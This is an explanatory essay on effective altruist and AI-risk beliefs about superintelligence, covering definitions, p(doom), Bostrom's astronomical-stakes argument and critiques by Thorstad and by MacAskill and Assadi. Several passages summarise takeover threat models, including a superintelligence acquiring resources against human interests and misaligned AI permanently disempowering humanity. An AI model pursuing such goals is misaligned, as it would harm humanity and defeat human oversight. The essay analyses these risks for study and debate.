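# What effective altruists and the AI risk community believe about superintelligence and its stakes

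## Who the two communities are and which beliefs are in question

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer. The AI risk community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and writers who work on catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The two overlap, and outsiders often attribute to both the belief that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will soon bring either paradise or extinction. That belief combines separate claims about what people will build, when, how likely each outcome is and how much is at stake, and a person can accept some of these claims while rejecting others.

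### Effective altruism and its causes

Scholars at Oxford University first set out effective altruism as a formal idea. It grew quickly in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, reports that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply its ideas. They share a method of choosing causes, which is to look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and to give no extra weight to people for being nearby or similar to themselves.

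That method has led them to three main causes. In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell found that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, and one charity it recommends has handed out more than 500 million of them. In animal welfare, a coalition with EA-inspired donors has won more than 2,500 corporate commitments to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The third cause is catastrophic risk, chiefly from pandemics and AI. The case for working on AI risk is partly that few people work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even when they match or exceed human abilities. By the movement's own count, only a few thousand researchers work on it, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI more powerful.

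Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* describes the community as many groups, some of which help people alive today, while others try to protect future generations, work for animals, or build the movement itself. Someone could spend a whole career helping people alive today without ever forming a view on superintelligence.

Many of the members who do work on AI are longtermists. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly or, in its strong form, that they matter most. This view is a reason to worry about AI, but people can also worry without holding it, for example because they think AI might kill their children in fifteen years.

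### Where the AI risk community overlaps with EA

The clearest link between the two communities is money. Coefficient Giving, the EA-linked foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and EA-linked groups have funded alignment and safety research for years, as Scribner recounts. People with EA sympathies also helped start alignment teams at the major AI companies.

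It is less clear who belongs to which community. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had deep EA ties among its early staff and funders, yet neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says AI safety is becoming a separate movement. The field now has its own training programmes, and many recruits join because they care about AI, with no prior interest in EA. Olvera, a former diplomat who went to an EA conference in 2017, describes acquaintances who work on computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, many of whom would rather not be labelled "AI safety". This is one sympathetic insider's impression of a social circle, so it is decent evidence that the two groups are drifting apart but gives little indication of how far. The 2024 Effective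 Altruism Survey covers how many EA members put AI first.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than either community. The British mathematician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted on organism.earth). Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

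The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the idea its present name and a definition that many writers still follow. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could even be cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom's 2014 book dropped the comparison with the best brains and required only that the intellect think far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes.

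Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence and means AI that can do most human work. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) observe that the executives, researchers and activists who talk about AGI often disagree about what it is, and they doubt that humans are truly general. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes some of the confusion about what happens after AGI to people using "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

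AGI and superintelligence can be defined very far apart. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by contrast, must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must finish perhaps ten times sooner. AlphaGo does not count, because it is superhuman at only one board game. Current models are superhuman in many respects, but the paper does not yet consider them general enough to be AGI, even though its list of AI achievements includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

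A machine that outthought every individual human in every field, but was outperformed by a large corporation, would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's 1998 definition but not under the DeepMind team's. Two people who give different dates for superintelligence may simply be using different definitions.

### Six questions inside one belief

"Believing in superintelligence" can mean a position on any of the following, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

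1. Will anyone build it? A person can doubt this on technical grounds, or expect governments to forbid it.

2. When? People in both communities call their estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive "timelines". Good's forecast of the twentieth century failed. Bostrom argued in 1998 for the first third of the twenty-first, after comparing the growth of supercomputers with estimates of the brain's processing power that ranged from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second.

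3. How abruptly? The transition is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence and society adjusts or fails to. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware (1.5 times a year), more investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) together multiply effective computing power about tenfold each year. If each equal step in ability costs exponentially more computing, that yields only steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to computing, it yields exponential progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could push the growth rate itself upward until some bottleneck bends the curve. They suspect that a series of upheavals may be a better picture than a single jump.

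4. How likely is loss of control? *Effective altruism in depth* describes the worst case as one in which humans have as little say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. An argument for that outcome has many steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that evidence for one step, such as a badly specified objective, does not automatically support the whole path to catastrophe.

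5. How much of the future's value depends on the transition? Bostrom's argument that one transition could decide the whole future supports the answer "nearly all of it". Others expect later generations to face choices just as large.

6. What should people do about it? The odds alone do not decide this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned chances of disaster of roughly 10 to 25% in interviews, and that their companies went on building. Someone else could take the same odds as grounds for a worldwide halt.

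Someone can consistently expect superintelligence soon and think that most of the future's value doesn't depend on it, so critics can't infer a person's view of the stakes from their timelines. Ingrid, an invented civil servant, is sure that somebody will build superintelligence, and she expects it by 2032, less than a year after AGI. She would usually be described as a believer. But she puts the chance of losing control at 3%, and she thinks that most of what will make the future good or bad will still be undecided in 2033: which constitutions people write, which wars they avoid, and how their morals change over the next thousand years. She thinks perhaps a tenth of the future's value depends on the transition to superintelligence, so she favours mandatory safety tests for AI and donates to malaria charities.

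### What p(doom) measures

People in and around AI safety often summarize their views as "p(doom)", their estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The number means little unless they specify the outcome and the date.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course, possibly while people stay alive and prosperous. "Existential catastrophe" covers all three, since it means extinction or any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, could cause such a catastrophe without killing everyone.

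Nathan Barnard's forum post *Taboo P(doom)* shows that two people can give the same probability of doom and mean very different outcomes. One may be thinking of machines that take humans apart for their atoms, and the other of a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone lives well, but humanity misses almost all the value the future could have held. The second outcome is a disaster mainly by the standards of total utilitarians, who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever exist and so count the absence of a vast future population as an enormous loss. On many other moral views, it is a decent future with something missing. Barnard adds that the two dangers plausibly call for different countermeasures, which is a practical reason to distinguish them.

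Dates and conditions matter as much. Suppose a programmer and a philosopher both say 20%. The programmer means that AI will kill everyone by 2100. The philosopher means that humans will permanently lose control at some point, with or without deaths, if someone builds AGI. Now put the programmer's question to the philosopher, who gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives early enough for the whole sequence to play out by 2100, and thinks that one loss of control in four would end in extinction:

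P(extinction by 2100) = P(AGI in time) × P(loss of control, given AGI) × P(extinction, given loss of control) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025

The philosopher's answer is 2.5%, an eighth of the programmer's, though in casual conversation they would have thought they agreed. It is also unclear whether the number already allows for the efforts people will make to prevent the disaster. Someone who thinks the default outcome is terrible, but expects governments to act, could honestly report a high figure or a low one. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of the ambiguity by asking about a specific outcome and date, extinction or near-extinction by 2100.

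### Whose beliefs

A claim about what "they" believe also needs a population. It may refer to any of these:

- prominent authors, such as Bostrom, whose books are often all that outsiders know of either community;
- funders and the leaders of organisations, who decide which work gets money and staff;
- highly engaged members, for whom EA shapes a career or a large part of life;
- everyone who identifies with EA, including people who give to a charity each year and otherwise take little part;
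- AI safety researchers, some of whom have never called themselves effective altruists.

The groups overlap, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people in a sample differ systematically from the group they are supposed to represent. Suppose 200 people in a community of 1,000 expect an AI catastrophe, and everyone in it receives a questionnaire on AI risk. The worried people are keener to answer, so 60% of them reply, compared with 15% of the others. That gives 120 replies from each side, so half of the respondents are worried, although only a fifth of the community is. Surveying a community ten times larger would give the same proportions. Dividing each side's replies by its response rate would correct the error, but survey organisers seldom know those rates.

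Unrepresentative samples are also a problem for claims that don't come from surveys. Olvera calls the "doomers" a loud minority within AI safety, but bases this largely on conversations with people in Olvera's own circles, who are not a random sample. The writers whom journalists call for quotes aren't a random sample either, because journalists choose them for having written something striking.

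AI safety researchers' estimates are the hardest to interpret. People who already think catastrophe is likely have more reason to enter the field, so its members would probably give high estimates even if years of study had changed nobody's mind. Professional forecasters who become convinced of the danger may also quit to work on AI safety, which lowers the average estimate among the forecasters who remain. A gap between the two groups' estimates could come entirely from these career choices, in which case it wouldn't show which group is right.

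## Bostrom's argument that one transition could decide the whole future

Nick Bostrom made this argument in two papers, *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the papers he argues that the future could hold so many lives that even a tiny increase in humanity's chance of reaching it outweighs almost any other good. In the book he adds that the arrival of superintelligence may determine whether humanity reaches that future.

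### How many lives the future could hold

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he took to contain roughly 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, he supposed, a civilisation could use one star's energy to run a planet-sized computer at 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. The number of minds that could run at the same time is then

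10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each simulated person lives for a century, 10^38 potential lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster, or about 10^29 every second. Bostrom also made an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. It assumes ten billion biological humans around an average star, which gives 10^23 people in the supercluster and more than ten trillion potential lives lost per second of delay.

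In 2013 Bostrom showed that the argument does not depend on space travel either. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) describes the scenario in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. According to an online reading guide, *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom estimated in his 2014 book that the matter and energy within humanity's eventual reach could support at least 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives at about 10^27 operations per life.

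These estimates differ by 42 orders of magnitude. Bostrom argued that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge, and his next step works even with the smallest estimate.

### Why a tiny cut in risk outweighs so much

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up space settlement, even if every second of delay means 10^29 fewer lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do today might bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in exchange for one percentage point less existential risk. Bostrom summarised this as the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", which is close to Maxipok, his rule of thumb of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. According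 to the forum entry *astronomical waste*, other writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss that would follow if humanity never expanded, or expanded badly, rather than for the loss from delay.

The 2013 paper has the most quoted version of the sum. Take the Earth-bound future of 10^16 lives, and suppose that somebody reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

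10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

The expected gain is a hundred million lives. GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life with bednets at about $5,500, so saving that many people from malaria would cost about $550 billion, if there were that many to save.

This sum implies a duty to reduce the risk of extinction only if several moral premises hold. Creating a happy person has to count as a good, so that extinction is bad for more than the people it kills. Goods have to add up, so that a billion happy lives are worth something like a billion times as much as one. Lives in the distant future have to count about as much as present ones. And a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing 10^16 lives has to be worth as much as saving 10^8 people for certain. Someone who distrusts tiny chances of enormous benefits will deny this last premise. Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, similarly wrote in *Global Priority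 Setting and Existential Risk* that the priority of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future at all.

Bostrom argued that people don't have to be utilitarians to accept most of this. Someone who values friendship, noble character or art can reach the same conclusion, provided that a significant part of what they value adds up across people. He also thought the conclusion could hold with some discounting of the future, though this depends heavily on the rate. At 3% a year, the whole billion-year future of a constant population is worth only about 33 years of the present, and the Earth-bound version of the argument fails.

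The sum also assumes that the future lives would be good. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, since most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle the stars could presumably make its own lives worth living too. Researchers who study suffering risks are less sure. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) treats futures with severe suffering on an astronomical scale as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. If that is right, a larger future could contain far more suffering as well as far more good, and survival alone is a poor goal.

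### Why superintelligence is both a threat and a protection

The argument so far applies to asteroids and engineered viruses as well as AI, because they could also end humanity's future. A longtermist in 2003 might reasonably have worked on either of those threats instead.

Bostrom's case for the threat combines three claims. A machine much more intelligent than people could gain control of the Earth's resources. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make the machine benevolent. And almost any final goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources, including those people depend on. He concluded that extinction is a plausible default outcome if the machine's abilities grow explosively.

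Unlike an asteroid or a virus, superintelligence could protect people from other dangers if it goes well. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that it could virtually eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics by deploying countermeasures. He thought it would also reduce many risks of human origin, because it would make fewer mistakes than people do and recognise sooner when a new technology needed precautions. He therefore wanted superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous inventions such as advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could make nanotechnology safer, but having nanotechnology first would not help with the risks of superintelligence.

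He also distinguished two kinds of risk. "State" risks, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulate for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. Humanity takes a "step" risk once, when it makes a particular change. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading guide, reports that Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. On this view, humanity faces one very dangerous step and would be comparatively safe afterward. Anyone who accepts this view and the astronomical numbers has good reason to think that most of the future's value depends on how that step goes.

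### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's 2013 calculation treats a reduction in existential risk as an added chance of securing the entire future. But surviving this century only brings humanity to the next one, which may be just as dangerous. *High risk, low reward* develops this objection with a model that Thorstad took from Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose 2020 book put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Thorstad questioned only Bostrom's mathematics, and granted his ethical assumptions that future people count fully, that welfare can be added up, and that expected value is the right guide to action.

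Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, the same in every century. A century contributes its value only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4v, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

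Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century plus the expected value of all the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f·r × v/r = f·v

The risk r cancels out. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 82%, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. With r = 0.001 and the same f, the chance rises by only 0.0001, but survival is worth 1,000v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk is high or low. Even eliminating this century's risk can't gain more than v.

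A tenth of a century for all humanity is still very valuable, but most projects reduce risk by far less than 10%. Thorstad considers one that reduces this century's risk by one trillionth. If ten billion people live through the century, v is about 10^12 years of life, so the project is worth one year of life, and lifting a few families out of poverty could well do more good.

People who think the risk is high usually take that as a reason to make it the priority. In this model it isn't one, and in several variants it is a reason against:

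- If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fraction, the gain is larger when risk is low. One point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, and one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5v.
- If the action lowers risk by 10% in every future century at once, which would be an astonishing achievement, it gains only five-ninths of v when r = 0.2.
- If each century is worth more than the last, the gain grows, but mostly for optimists. Suppose the Nth century is worth N² times the present one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5v at r = 0.2 and 49,950v at r = 0.002.

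If settlers spread through space in all directions at a fixed speed, value would grow faster still, with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates that this raises the gain at r = 0.2 to 60.5v. He advises caution about the assumption because demographers expect the world's population to shrink and it is unclear whether anyone would want to keep expanding in every direction for centuries.

Thorstad thinks Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives is misleading for the same reason. The 10^-8 used to calculate it is a change in the chance that humanity lasts the full billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, humanity needs a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Thorstad points out that this is about a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20% that many longtermists estimate for the present century. On their own estimates,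 then, a reduction that looks trivially small would require the largest fall in risk in history.

Thorstad also applies his argument to an actual budget. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated that spending $250 billion to lower biological risks by 1% would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, on the most favourable of their three estimates of the threat. They ignored the other things that might kill everyone in the meantime. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200 on that estimate, and to between $12,500 and $625,000 on their least favourable one. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

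### The reply that we live in a time of perils

Thorstad's result depends on the danger continuing, and many people who worry about extinction believe that it won't. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a dangerous period between acquiring the technology to destroy itself and learning to control that technology, and that civilisations that survive this period become safe. Ord and others think humanity is in such a "time of perils" now.

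Suppose that the perils last for this century only and that the risk then falls to 0.0001 per century for good. The same 10% cut still raises the chance of surviving this century by 0.02. But survival now secures v/0.0001, or 10,000 centuries' worth of value, where before it secured five:

f·r × v/0.0001 = 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v

That is two thousand times the earlier answer, from the same action against the same danger. The entire difference comes from what happens after this century. If risk fell as far as one in ten million per century, which is roughly what Bostrom's billion-year future requires, the gain would be 200,000v. The perils also have to end soon. Thorstad's formula gives these values for the 10% cut, when risk during the perils is 20% per century:

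| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two patients who each face a 20% chance of dying per day. The first faces this risk only for this weekend and will have a long and happy life if they survive, so they should spend almost anything on surviving until Monday. The second faces it every day for the coming year, so they will almost certainly die before the year ends and would do better to enjoy the week.

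Anyone who holds that nearly all the future's value depends on the transition to superintelligence must believe both that the transition is dangerous and that a good transition would soon make humanity safe and keep it safe for an extremely long time. The second belief gets much less attention in public debate, though the argument depends on it just as much.

### Whether lasting safety is plausible

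Thorstad doubts it. He reasons that if risk is high because technology has become so destructive, more technology should raise it further. For risk to fall, something would have to reverse that trend, and he examines three candidates.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would happen or how it would reduce risk so sharply. He estimates the effect of unity by noting that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. If one of their governments began to care about all of humanity, it would be caring for at most twenty times as many people as before. It might then take existential risk twenty times as seriously, far short of what the argument needs. On patience, he argues that voters would probably remove a government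 much more patient than they are.

Growing wealth might do more to reduce risk. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, rich societies care less about further consumption and more about staying alive, so they spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but his main objection is that consumption causes the risk in the model, whereas the people who fear AI and engineered viruses think technology causes it. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a technique for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could be used to push them towards it. The result also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally, although each country would prefer the others to pay for safety.

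Space settlement, the remaining candidate, would help people survive an asteroid strike, which would hit only one planet, but it wouldn't protect them from the largest risks. Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand for the next century, against one in six for all risks combined. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that conquers the Earth but is then stopped by a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years away might be safe, but people won't reach them for millennia.

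In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance if a single entity able to manage existential risks came to control human civilisation. He judged the question too complicated for a single paper. But *Superintelligence* proposes this mechanism, so his doubts about wisdom, wealth and space largely do not apply to Bostrom's version of the argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against this view but describes it as common among those who expect superintelligence. On this view, either humanity fails to align AI and is permanently disempowered, or it succeeds and uses AI to solve all its other problems.

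The mechanism addresses some of Thorstad's complaints. He could find no process that would make eight billion people united and patient enough, but engineers might build a machine that is patient from the start, and a single machine would have no rivals it needed to cooperate with. However, several competing superintelligences would bring the rivalry back, perhaps with worse weapons. An entity strong enough to prevent every catastrophe for a million years could also make any flaw in its own goals permanent. The astronomical numbers depend on that level of safety, which requires a concentration of power that many people would consider a catastrophe in itself.

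A defender of Bostrom can also reply that one needn't be confident of lasting safety. If it has only a 1% chance, and the danger otherwise stays at 20% forever, the 10% cut is worth 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v. That is still about twenty times its value under the constant-risk model. This is a fair reply to anyone who merely finds the time of perils unlikely. But it makes the conclusion depend on a small probability of a very large benefit, and so puts more weight on the most contested of Bostrom's premises.

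### The case that counts only people now alive

Someone who rejects all of this can still think AI risk is among the world's most important problems. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, the expected toll is 800 million deaths. A programme that cut that risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation. Saving as many with bednets, at $5,500 per life, would cost $44 billion. On these assumptions, any programme that achieved this reduction for less would save lives at a lower cost than one of the best global health charities, even counting only people alive today. Thorstad accepts the form of this argument. He grants that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to living people alone, and says his models do little to challenge such work.

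This argument holds only if the risk is substantial and the remedy works. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 8,000 deaths, and fighting malaria is clearly the better cause. That change would barely affect the conclusion of a longtermist who uses Bostrom's numbers. It is also very hard to tell whether a given programme reduces AI risk by a tenth of a percentage point or not at all.

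Bostrom considered this outlook in 2003, calling it the person-affecting view. If extinction is bad only because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist, by about 40 years each on average, he thought it was a problem on the scale of poverty and disease, very important but not overwhelmingly so. He added that some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy radically longer and better lives, if the technology arrives in time. Someone who cares only about people now alive must therefore weigh the danger of haste against the certainty that many of them will die of old age during a delay.

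More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out that trade-off. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average living person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, then beats never launching it if

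(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, and observes that 170,000 people die every day while it decides. If the machines could only add 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. When he lets the launch wait for safety research, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow.

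The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, found this exclusive focus on the living very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work had done so much to found longtermism. Bostrom had not renounced that work, and wrote in a forum post introducing the paper that he had set the impersonal perspective aside and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. The calculation also leaves out much that living people care about, such as whether their children will outlive them and whether the world will go on after they die.

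Even so, his model gives living people a strong interest in AI safety. If success means 1,400 more years of life, each percentage point of risk reduces their life expectancy by 14 years. But waiting also means more deaths, since he assumes about one person in forty dies each year. If the risk of extinction starts at 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about two percentage points.

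## The 2026 dispute over whether futures are all or nothing

Thorstad accepted Bostrom's ethics but disputed his arithmetic. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) agree with Bostrom that the very long-term future matters greatly and that existential risk is important. But they argue that preventing catastrophe is not the only good way to improve that future, because a civilisation that survives could still turn out anywhere between nearly worthless and superb. William MacAskill, a philosopher, helped to found the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the challenge comes from inside the movement.

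### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Maxipok is the principle that people "pursuing the impartial good", or trying to do good without favouring anyone, should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. A permanent totalitarian state would not be OK, and neither would a world in which misaligned AI kept some humans alive the way people keep giant pandas. All OK outcomes count the same, from a mediocre future to the best one possible.

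Bostrom offered this as a rule of thumb. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. If many scenarios are about equally plausible and vary continuously in how good they are, he wrote, the concept "will be a less useful tool". The dispute is over whether the likely futures divide sharply or vary continuously.

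MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action, x, into two parts. They compare x with a baseline, b, in which the person wastes the time or money.

- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person takes action x, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person takes action x and no catastrophe happens, and Kb is the same value under the baseline.

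If a catastrophic future is worth zero, the action has an expected value of Px × Kx and the baseline has one of Pb × Kb. The difference between them is

EV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The part (Px − Pb)Kb, called existential impact, comes from making catastrophe less likely. The part Px(Kx − Kb), called trajectory impact, comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok leaves out trajectory impact.

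To show how that can go wrong, they imagine that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Set Kb at 100, and Kx is 95:

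EV = (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Under Maxipok, the governments should unite because that raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. But uniting would make the future worse in expectation.

The result depends on the danger passing within a century, as many results in Thorstad's models did. Suppose the terrorists would otherwise pose a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries, and nearly all the value lies beyond that. The chance of surviving all six centuries is 0.99^6, or about 94.1%. The governments should then unite, because a guaranteed future worth 95 is better than a 94.1% chance of one worth 100.

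A single hypothetical case can't refute a rule of thumb, so the two philosophers test a more exact version of Maxipok. According to this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall is also about as close to the best on existential impact alone. In their example, an action scores 90% of the maximum overall and 88% of the maximum on existential impact.

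This version would be true if the future satisfied a condition they call Dichotomy. Dichotomy is the claim that, across all possible futures, the differences intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe are "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". They cluster around a value near zero and a high value, and nobody can move a future out of these clusters. Trajectory impact would then be tiny, because differences within a cluster are small compared with the gap between the two clusters.

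### Whether surviving civilisations would converge

Bostrom suggested one reason to believe in Dichotomy: many good enough civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity pulling in any object that passes close enough.

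Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. Someone who wanted to keep their present goals could also avoid hearing moral arguments they suspected would change their mind. Evolutionary pressure would not force all societies to become alike either, since people who understood it could cooperate to resist it.

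A more interesting argument for convergence, from economics, is that people's selfish wants tend to run out, while their moral wants may not. Suppose someone gets ln(s) units of satisfaction from spending s dollars on themselves, and m/1,000,000 units from spending m dollars on doing good. They care very little about morality and will spend their first million dollars entirely on themselves. After that, another dollar of selfish spending is worth less to them than a dollar of moral spending, so with a trillion dollars they will devote 99.9999% to doing good. If future people are that rich, even those with weak moral motives could devote most of the universe's resources to doing good.

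But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to keep collecting star systems. Rivalry can also use up any amount of resources. One person who wants to be the richest alive will stop once they are, but a million people competing for that position never will. Moral motives can also be mistaken. A civilisation might spend its trillions on temples to its god because it sincerely believes this is right.

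I think the temples are a greater problem for convergence than the dictator, because they don't require anyone to be wicked or indifferent. A commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, offered a partial answer. People who want to do whatever turns out to be right should pool their evidence and move towards the same moral views. The commenter admitted that this fails for people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't make them agree.

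### Whether goodness has a ceiling

Dichotomy could also hold if very good futures are easy to reach because value has an upper limit. In a theory of this kind, the value of an outcome is

V = f(v1 + v2 + … + vn)

where v1 to vn are the levels of wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and f always rises but never passes a ceiling. The hyperbolic tangent behaves this way. A total wellbeing of 3 units gives it 99.5% of its maximum, so a future ten times larger can add only the remaining half a per cent.

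Common sense gives some support to the idea that there is a ceiling on how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace, with nature restored and very little animal suffering. Few people would trade this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling also protects against arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else.

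However, the ceiling must be low enough that most surviving futures come near it. It must also be high enough that the present world hasn't already done so, or there would be little to gain from surviving. The theory also makes the value of an action today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared. If there are very many aliens, humanity can change the universe's total only slightly, and a smooth value curve is nearly straight over such a small change. Someone who believes in the ceiling should then act much like someone who thinks value has no limit.

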